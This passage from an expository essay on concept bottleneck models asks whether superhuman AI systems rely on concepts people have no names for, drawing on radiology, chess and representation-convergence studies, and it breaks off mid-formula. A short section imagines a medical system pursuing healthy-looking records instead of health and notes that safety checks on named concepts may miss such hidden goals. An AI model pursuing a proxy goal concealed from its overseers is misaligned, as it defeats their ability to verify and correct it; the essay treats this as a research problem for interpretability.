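# Human-Named Concepts and the Reasoning of Superhuman AI Systems

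## What it means for a model to reason in named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that must base its answers on a list of concepts that people have named and can recognise, such as "bone spur" in an X-ray of a knee or "black wings" in a photograph of a bird. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how AI systems arrive at their outputs, build these models so that users can see which concepts an answer is based on. The design has done well on some tasks where human experts already know what to look for. Its value for a system that outperforms every expert is less clear, because such a system may rely on considerations that have never occurred to anyone and so could not be put on the list in advance.

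A concept here is a distinction that a person or a model draws between cases and uses in thinking or computing. For example, a radiologist separates knees with bone spurs from knees without them and grades the two differently. A network can also separate cases, though not necessarily in the same way. A concept is named if people have a word or short description for it and can label examples of it. An unnamed concept is one that a model uses but that people currently have no word or short description for.

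### From pixels to an answer

An X-ray enters an ordinary network as a list of numbers, one for each pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results in many combinations, applies a simple fixed function to each sum and passes the resulting list to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer outputs the answer, such as a severity grade. Over thousands of training examples, an algorithm compares the network's answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers in between, called activations, and training shapes them only through their effect on the error. One activation might happen to rise and fall with bone spurs, while another might follow some mixture of bone texture, camera angle and joint width that appears in no textbook.

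One can search such a network for familiar concepts afterwards, for instance by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict "bone spur" from the activations. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried this on knee X-rays and found that probes recovered the clinical concepts less accurately than a model built around those concepts did. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the network, and the grade may not depend on it.

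Their alternative computes the answer from the concepts. The input is *x*, the concepts are *c* and the answer is *y*. A first network *g* turns the X-ray into concept scores, *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), and a second network *f* turns the scores into a grade, *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*). The whole model is therefore *f*(*g*(*x*)), and *f* receives only the scores, not the X-ray. Each training example needs the correct grade and the correct value of every concept, so that the model can be trained to predict both. Once trained, the model predicts the concepts itself. In the knee task, radiologists had scored ten concepts, including narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs and calcification, and the answer was a four-level grade of osteoarthritis. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the more general form now in use, in which the concept encoder *g* and the label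 predictor *f* may both be deep networks.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the model scores two concepts, spurs and narrowing, from 0 to 3 and averages the two scores to get the grade. For one knee X-ray, *g* scores spurs at 3 and narrowing at 1, so the grade is 2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes the 3 to a 0, which lowers the grade to 0.5. This change, called a concept intervention, corrects the model and also gives a counterfactual explanation: the model would have graded this knee 0.5 if the spur score had been 0.

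The intervention also gives a usable definition of what a decision depends on. A concept is decision-relevant if changing its value inside the model would change the model's output.

The effect of changing a concept depends on the case. If the toy model took the larger of the two scores instead of their average, and both were 3, lowering either one alone would leave the grade at 3, while lowering both would reduce it. An auditor who lowered one score at a time on that X-ray would wrongly conclude that neither concept mattered.

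The definition also concerns what affects the model's output, whether or not it affects the disease. Koh and colleagues imagine a model that grades arthritis partly by swelling because the two occur together. Swelling is decision-relevant in that model, even though inducing it in a patient would not cause arthritis.

Nothing in the definition requires that the concept have a name. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, a mostly theoretical paper on language models, write the test as an inequality between probabilities,

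P(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z* + *δ*)) ≠ P(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z*)),

where *Z* is some internal variable, *Y* is an observable consequence, and "do" marks that the researcher sets the value instead of merely observing it. A researcher can run this test on a pattern of activations without any idea of what the pattern stands for. So one may know where a concept sits in a network and what follows from changing it, and still be unable to state which distinction it draws.

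### Four things "no human name" can mean

The phrase "concepts without human names" covers at least four situations, and they call for different responses from someone designing a bottleneck.

The mildest case is a concept that lacks a word only because nobody had noticed it, and that people can learn from examples. Without special training, ophthalmologists cannot tell above chance whether a photograph of a retina comes from a man or a woman, but networks can. A table in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* lists an earlier network that scored 0.97 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a network of this kind to look for the features responsible, then taught them to 26 ophthalmologists. Before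 training, the doctors did no better than chance or than a group of 31 non-experts. Afterwards, their performance improved by a very large margin (an effect size of 2.63 standard deviations). An abstract of the same work, *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, lists the features that held up on fresh data, which include longer and more branched blood vessels and a darker region around the optic disc in male eyes. All of them can be described in ordinary words. However, an effect size does not show how close the doctors came to the network, so the network may well have been using more than they learned. Once someone has found a concept of this sort, the designer of a bottleneck can add it to the vocabulary.

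Other concepts may be describable only at great length. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) grant that a natural-language description may exist for any concept a machine has, but they object to the length. They give the example of lacking the word "house", where we would have to spell out the idea each time and could not form compounds such as "houseboat". They propose coining new words for such concepts.

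That remedy works only if the long description is still short enough for somebody to take in once, and Pierucci and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Inside a network, a concept sorts the possible internal states into two groups. If there are *N* states, there are 2^*N* ways to sort them. *N* is finite in a real network, so a complete list of the states in one group always counts as a description. But a hundred activations that can each be on or off have about 10^30 joint states, and a list of that length would be useless. Pierucci and colleagues concede that nearly all of these sortings are arbitrary and that a trained network uses only a tiny selection of them. Counting the possible sortings therefore doesn't show whether the ones in use have short descriptions.

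Some concepts may be beyond people altogether, however well they are taught. Pierucci and colleagues coin the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model uses and for which no adequate human concept exists. For example, a single internal feature might respond to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule reads, and a late branch that changes the result of a program. A person would call all of these "violated expectation", but the model might be grouping them by something more exact that the phrase only approximates. This example, like the others in the paper, is hypothetical, and it isn't obvious what would count as finding a real one. The paper's criterion is that a structure should be stable and affect behaviour while the available methods of interpretation give only a weak or shifting account of it. A concept that people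 could learn next year with better teaching would meet that criterion today, so failure to interpret something is evidence that it is hard to understand, but only weak evidence that it is impossible. Hewitt and colleagues are more hopeful about concepts just beyond present understanding. They cite work that drew new concepts, which they call "alien, but learnable", from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

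In the last situation, every concept on the list is familiar, but nobody can follow what the model does with them. New combinations of familiar parts are often easy to grasp. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of a mermaid, which anyone who knows women and fish can picture. Combinations become harder to follow when there are many concepts and they interact. *Concept Bottleneck Models* also includes a bird-identification task with 112 yes-or-no attributes. These form 6,216 pairs, not counting triples, and if *f* is a deep network, the effect of any attribute may depend on all the others.

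Interpretability researchers call the property lost here simulatability. As Billa (2026) restates the idea in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a model is simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it and work out its output for a given input, which the limits of human attention soon rule out. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) concluded that long rule lists and deep decision trees may therefore be less transparent than a small neural network, even though each of their steps is legible. A richer vocabulary does not help and may make the problem worse, since each added concept is one more for *f* to combine.

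### Two claims to be judged

People who hope that named concepts will make very capable systems safe to rely on implicitly make two claims. The performance claim is that a system restricted to named concepts can match a superhuman one at its task. The transparency claim is that the restricted system's concept scores, and the way they enter its answer, show what it bases its decisions on.

Because *f* receives only the scores, any two inputs with the same scores must get the same answer: if *g*(*x*) = *g*(*x*′), then *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*g*(*x*′)). Suppose two X-rays agree on every named concept, but a superhuman system correctly gives them different answers. A bottleneck model whose scores report only those concepts must get at least one of the X-rays wrong. How often this happens depends on completeness, the degree to which the named concepts contain everything in the input that is relevant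 to the answer.

The claim is not false by definition, because a model might beat every radiologist by measuring joint space more exactly than any eye can, or by weighing the ten familiar signs more consistently, without needing an eleventh. Hewitt and colleagues, however, expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines pass human level. They cite the 37th move of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players and may have rested on a pattern people had not thought of. They assume that machines and people conceptualise the world differently, and do not try to prove it.

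The best-known results do not settle whether limiting a model to named concepts makes it less accurate. On the knee task, the strongest bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues had a typical error of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, against 0.44 for an ordinary network, so the restriction did not make the predictions less accurate. But radiologists use those same ten concepts to assign the grade that the model has to predict, so the list was close to complete. For a task on which machines surpass people, the list of named concepts may be less complete.

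The transparency claim can fail even where the performance claim holds. During training, a score labelled "bone spur" may come to include other information that helps predict the grade, a fault researchers call leakage. Some designs also add a side channel, which lets information reach the answer without passing through the named concepts. In either case, the model may do as well as an unrestricted one because it isn't limited to what the labels mean. High accuracy on a task that seems to need unnamed concepts should therefore make an auditor more suspicious of the readings.

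For a knee grader this may be tolerable, since a second radiologist can check the grade. It is more serious for someone trying to verify what goal a system's choices serve. Imagine two medical systems, one that selects treatments to make patients healthy and one that selects them to make patients' records look healthy. As long as the records are accurate, both systems give the same advice, so observers can't tell them apart by the advice alone. Examining what determines each choice could distinguish them, but only if the score labelled "patient's health" tracks health and the choice actually depends on that score.

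Pierucci and colleagues raise the same objection to current safety testing, which looks for deception, power seeking and other behaviour that people already know how to describe. These terms may fit a system's behaviour but misdescribe the internal variable that caused it. They add that a table of a system's preferences can summarise its choices without identifying what produced them. If an unnamed concept determines a system's decision, checking only named concepts may not reveal a problem.

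Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, often describe this in terms of an ontology, the set of things and properties that a person or model uses to represent the world. A bottleneck's list of concepts is part of a human ontology that designers impose on a network, and the network's own ontology may divide the world differently.

Evaluators of such a design can first estimate whether the task needs concepts that people lack, then consider the choice of vocabulary and architecture. They can then measure how much of the model's decision depends on the named concepts and try to name what those concepts leave out. Next, they can check whether each label means what the model represents. This check runs into the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a model to report what it knows, including what its human judges cannot verify. Evaluators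 need the results of all these steps before they can decide what the readings show about the system's goals.

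## Estimating whether a task needs concepts people lack

Before building a concept bottleneck, developers have to guess whether the list of named concepts will be long enough. A trained network may use an unnamed concept even if its task doesn't need one, because another network could do equally well with named concepts alone. A task needs unnamed concepts only if every system restricted to named ones performs worse than the best unrestricted system. Most published arguments and experiments concern what models use, so they are only indirect evidence of what tasks need.

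### Grounds for expecting familiar concepts

Pierucci and colleagues, who raise the possibility of unnamed concepts, accept that learning from text people wrote should give language models concepts that largely overlap with human ones. Human categories are prominent regularities in that text, and later training on instructions and ratings selects for them again. A model predicting the next word of a pathology report, for example, will do better if it separates benign tumours from malignant ones, because the pathologist made that distinction when writing the report. But good prediction may also depend on intermediate quantities that no writer had in mind, and a large overlap doesn't guarantee that people have concepts for those.

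The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in a series of posts in 2020 and 2021, extends the expectation to systems that have never read human text. Consider a box of gas. It contains something like 10^23 molecules, but almost nothing about their individual positions matters to a thermometer across the room. What still matters at a distance fits into a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure. If *X* is the full state of the gas and *Y* is something far away, there is a short summary *f*(*X*) for which

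P(*Y* | *X*) ≈ P(*Y* | *f*(*X*)).

Wentworth's hypothesis is that most of the world has such summaries, that many different kinds of learner will find roughly the same ones, and that human concepts such as "tree" or "bone" are among them. A superhuman system would then share many of our concepts because it could discard the same details we do. The hypothesis is weakest for specialised tasks, because the details a system can discard depend on what it has to predict. A system that predicts one patient's pain from one X-ray may need details that everyone else can ignore.

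Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a related, measurable claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality, and they give three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A larger network is more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, and the researchers expect this preference to strengthen as networks grow.

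They also derive the endpoint for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. At its optimum, the similarity between its representations of two observations is

⟨*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)⟩ = log [P(*x*₁ | *x*₂) / P(*x*₁)] + constant,

which measures how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. If images and sentences are both lossless records of the same underlying events, the probabilities on the right are the same for both, so an image network and a text network end up with the same similarities. Real images and sentences are not lossless. Huh and colleagues themselves note that a picture cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not convey the sight of a total eclipse.

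### How far trained networks agree

To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues compared neighbours. For each picture in a captioned set, one lists the *k* pictures that a vision network represents as most similar to it, then the *k* captions that a language network represents as most similar to its caption, and counts how many items appear on both lists. For *n* pictures the score is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)| / *k*,

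where *N*ᴬ(*i*) and *N*ᴮ(*i*) are the two lists for picture *i*. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a range of tasks agreed with one another more than the weak ones did. Language networks also agreed more with vision networks as they got better at predicting text. The score in that comparison reached only 0.16, however, out of a possible 1. With ten neighbours per list, the networks shared between one and two of them on average. Huh and colleagues leave it open whether the rest is noise or a real difference.

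A score of 0.16 is still well above chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that two unrelated networks would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is about 0.01 for *k* = 10 neighbours among *n* = 1,024 pictures. They focus mainly on global measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compare two networks' similarities across all pairs of inputs. These measures give unrelated networks a positive score that grows with the number of activations per layer. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which inflates the score further because deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. Bigger networks could therefore appear to converge when they don't.

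Their correction shuffles the captions so that each goes with the wrong picture, repeats the whole calculation many times, and finds a threshold *τ* that shuffled data rarely exceed. The corrected score is

*S*′ = max[(*S* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), 0].

For instance, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 gives a corrected score of 0.125. Across 204 pairs of vision and language networks, the correlation between CKA and the language network's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

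Researchers still dispute this reading. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that it compares a local measure of which items are related with global measures of how far apart they are, so two things change at once. They built a global measure that ignores distances by linking all the items in each network into the shortest possible tree and counting the links that two trees share. This overlap also grew with ability after the correction, but it weakened as they required the lengths of the shared links to match more closely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree measure largely repeats the local one. They also show that correcting a best match over layers can itself remove a global trend. At fixed layers, the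 corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

For someone designing a bottleneck, how fine-grained the networks' agreement is matters more than whether it is global. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that neighbour overlap collapses when the test set grows and the number of neighbours stays fixed. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to scale, because the ten nearest neighbours lie closer in a larger set, which makes the test finer. Either way, the networks agree better on coarse groupings than on fine ones. People mostly have words for the coarse groupings, but a superhuman system's advantage presumably comes from judging close cases.

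All these scores also compare networks with other networks. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two networks might converge on the same distinction without anyone having a word for it. Some evidence connects the convergence to people. Huh and colleagues reproduce a finding that distances between colours in language models resemble the distances people perceive. They also warn that researchers often set out to imitate human performance, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Their argument does not cover systems built for a single purpose, as they acknowledge. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that part of the measured alignment may be spurious correlation, and that correlation alone does not establish that two networks represent the same thing.

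### Grounds for expecting unfamiliar ones

Chris Olah, one of the founders of neural network interpretability, has conjectured that human concepts appear most clearly in models near human ability. Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) as a curve of interpretability against model strength. On this curve, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to express the right concepts and rely on confused approximations. Near human level, the abstractions become crisp and the models become easier to understand again. Beyond human level, Olah expected the abstractions to become increasingly alien and interpretability to decline.

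The curve is a guess about a general tendency, and it treats strength as one quantity. A system that surpasses people by calculating faster with human concepts could go far beyond human level without entering the alien region. The conjecture is also compatible with the view of Huh and colleagues, since all strong models could converge on something other than the human ontology.

Pierucci and colleagues put the possibility in terms of sets. Let *M* contain the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and let *H* be the part of *M* that people can adequately relate to concepts they have. What remains is

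*X* = *M* \ *H*,

the model's xeno-representations. The definition leaves open whether *X* contains anything. It also lets the boundary move, since teaching people a new concept transfers a member of *X* to *H* without any change in the model.

They then ask why interpretability research keeps finding familiar concepts if *X* may be large, and answer that most methods can find little else. A probe needs labelled examples, and people can label only what they recognise. Other methods construct an internal direction from a contrast a researcher chose, such as honest versus dishonest answers. Even when a method starts without labels, researchers usually count it as successful if someone can attach a readable label to the result. The long record of finding sentiment, refusal and truthfulness inside models therefore shows that *H* is large but reveals very little about *X*. This argument is a good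 reason to discount the record, but it isn't positive evidence for unnamed concepts.

The paper's mathematical argument is meant to show that concepts people lack could exist. People describe things with finite strings of symbols from a finite or countable alphabet. There are only countably many such strings, so the set *D* of properties that some description picks out is countable. Let *Z* be the set of a network's possible internal states, idealised as infinite. A property of these states is a subset of *Z*, and by Cantor's theorem an infinite set has uncountably many subsets. Some properties must therefore lie outside *D*, so no finite description picks them out.

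The proof is valid, but no model could use the properties it finds. A trained network consists of a program and a list of weights, each stored to a limited number of digits, so the whole network is a finite string. Any distinction the network computes therefore has a finite description, namely the piece of program that computes it, and belongs to *D*. For example, "the states in which activation 4,012 exceeds 0.7" is a finite string. No stored program could compute the properties outside *D*. Pierucci and colleagues do not claim that models use those properties, and they call the question of which properties a model uses empirical. For real networks, what matters is again how long the descriptions are, and counting cannot determine that.

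### Davidson's objection

Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) argues that the idea of concepts beyond all translation makes no sense. Davidson identifies a conceptual scheme with a language, or a set of languages that translate into one another, so a truly different scheme would be a language we could not translate. He then asks what could show that an activity was a language at all if we could translate none of it. He thinks we could not answer that its sentences are largely true, because we have no grasp of truth for a language that is independent of translating it into our own.

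Davidson's argument against partial failure is different. To interpret a speaker at all, we must assume that most of what the speaker believes is what we also think is true, because otherwise we could not assign meanings to the words. Any remaining oddity could then always be a difference of opinion rather than of concepts. Davidson concludes that we can't make sense of saying either that conceptual schemes differ or that they are all one.

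Davidson's argument against total failure loses its main premise when applied to a neural network, because interventions can provide evidence that the network draws a distinction without anyone having to translate it. Davidson was writing about speakers and their beliefs, where no comparable evidence was available. Someone who shares his view could reply that an activation pattern is not a concept in his sense. That may be right, but the designer of a bottleneck still loses accuracy if the pattern is missing from the list.

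Thomas Nagel's reply to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) is also hard to dismiss. He imagines a community of adults whose mental age never exceeds nine. They could not understand general relativity, and a philosopher among them could use Davidson's reasoning to conclude that there was nothing there to understand. Similarly, some other mind might understand things that we cannot.

Davidson's point about partial failure holds up better. When a label fits a model's internal variable in most cases and fails in a few, the pattern of agreement alone isn't enough to tell whether the model is using a different concept, using ours and making mistakes, or using ours and correcting our mistakes.

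### Chess

Chess is a good place to look for evidence, because people have named its concepts for centuries and machines have long played it better than people do. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched its network for human concepts. They drew positions from 100,000 recorded games and computed the value of each concept in each position. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that evaluates positions by adding up scores for factors such as material, mobility, king safety, threats and passed pawns. The team wrote another 116, such as whether a piece is pinned.

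For every concept and each of the network's 20 blocks of layers, they trained a linear probe to predict the concept from the block's 16,384 activations, with a penalty that forced the probe to rely on few of them. They scored numerical concepts by

*r*² = 1 − (squared prediction error) / (variance of the concept),

which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the mean. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board and on random targets. From the tenth block of a well-trained network, the probe predicted Stockfish's total score with an *r*² above 0.75. When the team tried to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation from differences in piece counts, the weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. King safety and mobility became useful predictors later in training.

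A superhuman system trained without human data rediscovered much of human chess. This counts against a strong form of Olah's conjecture, under which familiar concepts would have disappeared.

Low probe scores are harder to interpret. Several concepts, disproportionately ones about pawns, had low scores at every layer. That might mean that AlphaZero does not use them, but the penalty on the probes may also have kept them from detecting concepts spread over many squares. Some of the errors followed a pattern. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search will resolve it, while AlphaZero's network has to predict more of what follows. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into 720 recurring patterns without labels. They could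 interpret some, including one that counts the opposing pieces able to reach a square, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained.

Probes for human concepts cannot measure how much those unexplained patterns matter, because a network that contained every human concept and a thousand others would pass every probe. As with the knee probes, a recovered concept may also play no part in the output. Later work does suggest that AlphaZero has concepts outside the human list. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the study in which grandmasters were taught AlphaZero's concepts, reports features in the program's games that are absent from human games.

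Stockfish gives better evidence about whether chess needs concepts people lack, because its developers replaced named concepts with a learned evaluation in the same program. Until 2020, it combined hand-written evaluation terms with a very deep search, which was enough to beat any human player. In August 2020, the developers added a small neural network that takes the locations of the pieces relative to the kings as input and has no named terms inside. In their own tests, the new version was roughly 90 Elo points stronger, which means an expected score of about 63% against the old version. They later deleted the hand-written evaluation.

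Restricting a chess program to named concepts does not necessarily make it 90 points weaker, because the older program could have recovered at least part of that difference by searching for longer. The developers trained the early networks to predict the scores that Stockfish gave after searching some way ahead, and those scores came from the hand-written terms. The network therefore learned to estimate, without that extra search, what named concepts and more search would have found, and it used something that people had not named to do so. Chess at a superhuman level did not need unnamed concepts, although they apparently improved the best play possible within a fixed time.

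However, when a deep search chooses a move by comparing millions of positions, nobody can follow the comparison, even though it rests on familiar terms.

Endgame tablebases are the extreme case. A program builds one by working backwards from every checkmate with a given set of pieces, marking each position as won, lost or drawn. Tablebases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces and give perfect play. In one seven-piece position, the stronger side can force mate in 549 moves. Tim Krabbé, a Dutch writer and chess player, said of an earlier record-length win that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than a beginner does.

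A chess tablebase only looks up answers, so it has no concepts to discover. It shows that a correct answer can have no known explanation shorter than the calculation. But people have sometimes learned from the tables. Players had long believed that a knight could hold out against two bishops from a certain defensive set-up, until a database by Ken Thompson showed in 1983 that the bishops generally win. Nobody has proved that the long wins lack an explanation people could understand. A network playing the same endings could not store the whole table, so it would have to compress it.

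### Signals that people do not see

The rules of chess settle who won, but in medicine people choose which answer a model learns to predict, and that choice can hide the need for a new concept. The knee model described earlier, for example, learned to reproduce a grade that radiologists assign from known signs. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, instead trained a network on knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients reported. Black patients in the data reported more pain than other patients whose knees had the same grade, and many doctors would look for the cause outside the knee, such as in stress. The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of this racial gap in pain, while the network's prediction accounted for 43%.

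The result suggests that the X-rays contain information about knee pain that the standard grade omits. This may not involve a new concept, since the network might measure familiar signs more finely than a coarse grade records. The network might also have partly learned to recognise race, which could shrink the racial gap without detecting anything wrong with the knee. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) found that networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from X-rays in which experts see no indication of it. To separate these explanations, one would have to check whether the prediction still tracks pain among patients of the same race with the same detailed radiographic scores.

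Both studies involve information that people miss. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that such information is common in ordinary photographs. They started from adversarial examples, images that someone has altered so slightly that people notice nothing while a classifier changes its answer. For a task with labels *y* = ±1, they call a feature *f* useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[*y f*(*x*)] > 0. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change *δ* to each image:

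E[min over *δ* of *y f*(*x* + *δ*)] > 0.

Their claim is that classifiers rely heavily on features that are useful but not robust, and that people cannot see.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trained a network on pictures that looked mislabelled to people. Each picture had been altered imperceptibly until another classifier gave it a randomly chosen label, which then became its label in the training set. A picture of a dog, for example, might be altered until the classifier answered "cat", and then labelled "cat". When tested on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on a ten-class benchmark where guessing would give 10%. Only the alterations connected the training pictures with their labels, so the alterations towards "cat" must have contained patterns that also occur in pictures of real cats.

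Other researchers accept the result but dispute what it shows. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool a classifier but teach a new network nothing about real images, so some adversarial examples are mere faults. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the invisible features are much less useful to networks trained with other objectives. A feature of the world should presumably be useful to many kinds of learner. The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested in 2020 that the patterns may be artefacts, products of the way an instrument interacts with the world. He thought they could still have value, since scientists have learned to exploit some artefacts. The Doppler shift, for example, changes the pitch of a passing siren but also reveals how fast the siren is moving.

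This dispute affects how to interpret a loss of accuracy in a bottleneck model, which is restricted to named concepts. If the model does worse because it cannot use a real sign of disease, the list of concepts is incomplete. But the missing information may instead be a trace that one hospital's scanner leaves in the image, in which case the restriction may be an advantage when the model is used at another hospital.

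In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a language model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. A person reading the numbers would find nothing about owls. The effect largely vanished when the two models started from different base models. So a pattern that no one can read changed a model's behaviour, but the pattern seems to depend on the two models sharing a base model and to reflect no fact about the world that a task could require.

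Pierucci and colleagues point to scientific models of touch, animal sounds and smell, for which ordinary language has few words. One example is the Principal Odor Map, which places molecules in a learned space according to how they smell. The same space also predicts neural and behavioural responses in distantly related animals. It could plausibly contain distinctions that people have not named. But the map was trained on people's descriptions of smells, such as "fruity" and "smoky", so it also shows how much a model can learn starting from human words.

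### Judging a new task

The easiest thing to check is where the correct answers come from. If experts produce them by applying known criteria, as radiologists do when they grade a knee, the named concepts are probably nearly sufficient. They are less likely to be sufficient when the answer is an outcome that nobody derives from those criteria, such as reported pain, survival, or the result of a game. A model trained on human writing is also more likely to use human categories than one trained on self-play or raw sensor readings, although AlphaZero learned many of them through self-play.

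The source of the superhuman performance also matters. If it comes from speed, exact measurement or consistency, familiar concepts may be enough. A practical test, suggested by the example of Stockfish, is to give the version limited to named concepts more time or finer measurements and see whether the gap to the unrestricted system closes. If it stays open, the case for a missing concept is stronger.

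A remaining gap may come from an artefact. If the signal belongs to the task, independently trained networks should find it too, preferably using different training methods and data from different places. The comparisons by Gröger and colleagues are a reason to check such agreement against shuffled data. Even if the networks agree, people may still be able to learn the concept once someone isolates it.

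A newer kind of sign that a concept is missing comes from the relations among the concepts already on the list. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other, but descending towards the centre of the Earth shortens both distances. The contradiction is a sign that the traveller lacks the concept of depth.

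Their test checks a network for the same symptom. It measures how each pair aligns among two named concepts and one pattern extracted from the activations without labels, giving more weight to directions that affect the answer. If both named concepts align with the pattern in the same sense, they should align with each other. When they oppose each other instead, the trio is "frustrated". In 50 simulations of a round Earth and 50 of a flat one, the weighted score was reliably higher for the round Earth (*p* = 0.005), while an unweighted version showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.12).

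A high score is a reason to look for a missing concept, but a low score is weaker evidence that the list is complete. For example, in the flat version of the simulation, depth still helped determine the correct answer, but it was unrelated to the two distances and so produced no contradiction between them.

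## Choosing the concepts and the architecture

Anyone who builds a concept bottleneck has to decide where the concepts come from, how to train the two halves of the model, what form a concept score takes, and whether to let any information bypass the scores. The options that most improve accuracy often make the scores harder to trust.

### Where the list comes from

Experts, such as the radiologists who scored the knee X-rays, are the most direct source of concepts. For the bird task, Koh and colleagues started from attributes that ordinary people had marked in photographs, such as wing colour and beak shape. These marks were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote for each species. If most photographs of crows were marked "black wings", every crow received that label, even in pictures that hid the wings. They also dropped rare attributes, which left 112. Each species then had one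 fixed pattern of attributes that nearly identifies it. The birds and the knees are both favourable cases because the list of concepts was close to complete before training began.

Expert labels are expensive, and each new task needs its own. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023) instead started with an already trained network. For a concept such as "stripes", they collected pictures with and without stripes and found the direction in the network's activations that best separates the two groups. A new picture's score for the concept is how far it lies along that direction, and a linear classifier uses the concept scores to predict the answer. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% for the original network to 52.0%. On skin lesions, with concepts taken from dermatology, a ranking measure on which 1 is perfect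 fell only from 0.963 to 0.947.

A language model can also generate the list of concepts. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Das and colleagues asked GPT-3 which features help to recognise each class, then removed phrases that were too long, redundant or too close to the name of the class. They replaced human labels with scores from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, their model reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. This method makes bottlenecks possible for tasks where nobody has labelled the concepts, but a language model will mostly list features that people have already written about, and CLIP may score them incorrectly.

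*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reversed the order by finding the concepts before naming them. It trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It then named each direction after the word whose CLIP representation was closest to it. On ImageNet, the resulting bottleneck's accuracy was within about one percentage point of that of a classifier that used the same activations without concepts.

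The gaps are not strictly comparable because the studies used different networks. Still, it makes sense that discovery has the smallest gap, because it builds its vocabulary from what the network already represents. This also makes the names less reliable, since discovery assigns each direction the closest word even when the direction corresponds to no human concept.

### Training the two halves

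Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the concept encoder *g* and the label predictor *f*. In independent training, *g* learns to predict the concepts from the image, while *f* learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The two meet only afterwards, when *f* has to work with *g*'s imperfect predictions. In sequential training, *g* learns first and *f* then learns from its predictions, so *f* can allow for their usual errors. Joint training adjusts both networks at once to minimise

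Σᵢ [ *L*_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*ᵢ)), *y*ᵢ) + *λ* Σⱼ *L*_C(*g*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ), *c*ᵢⱼ) ],

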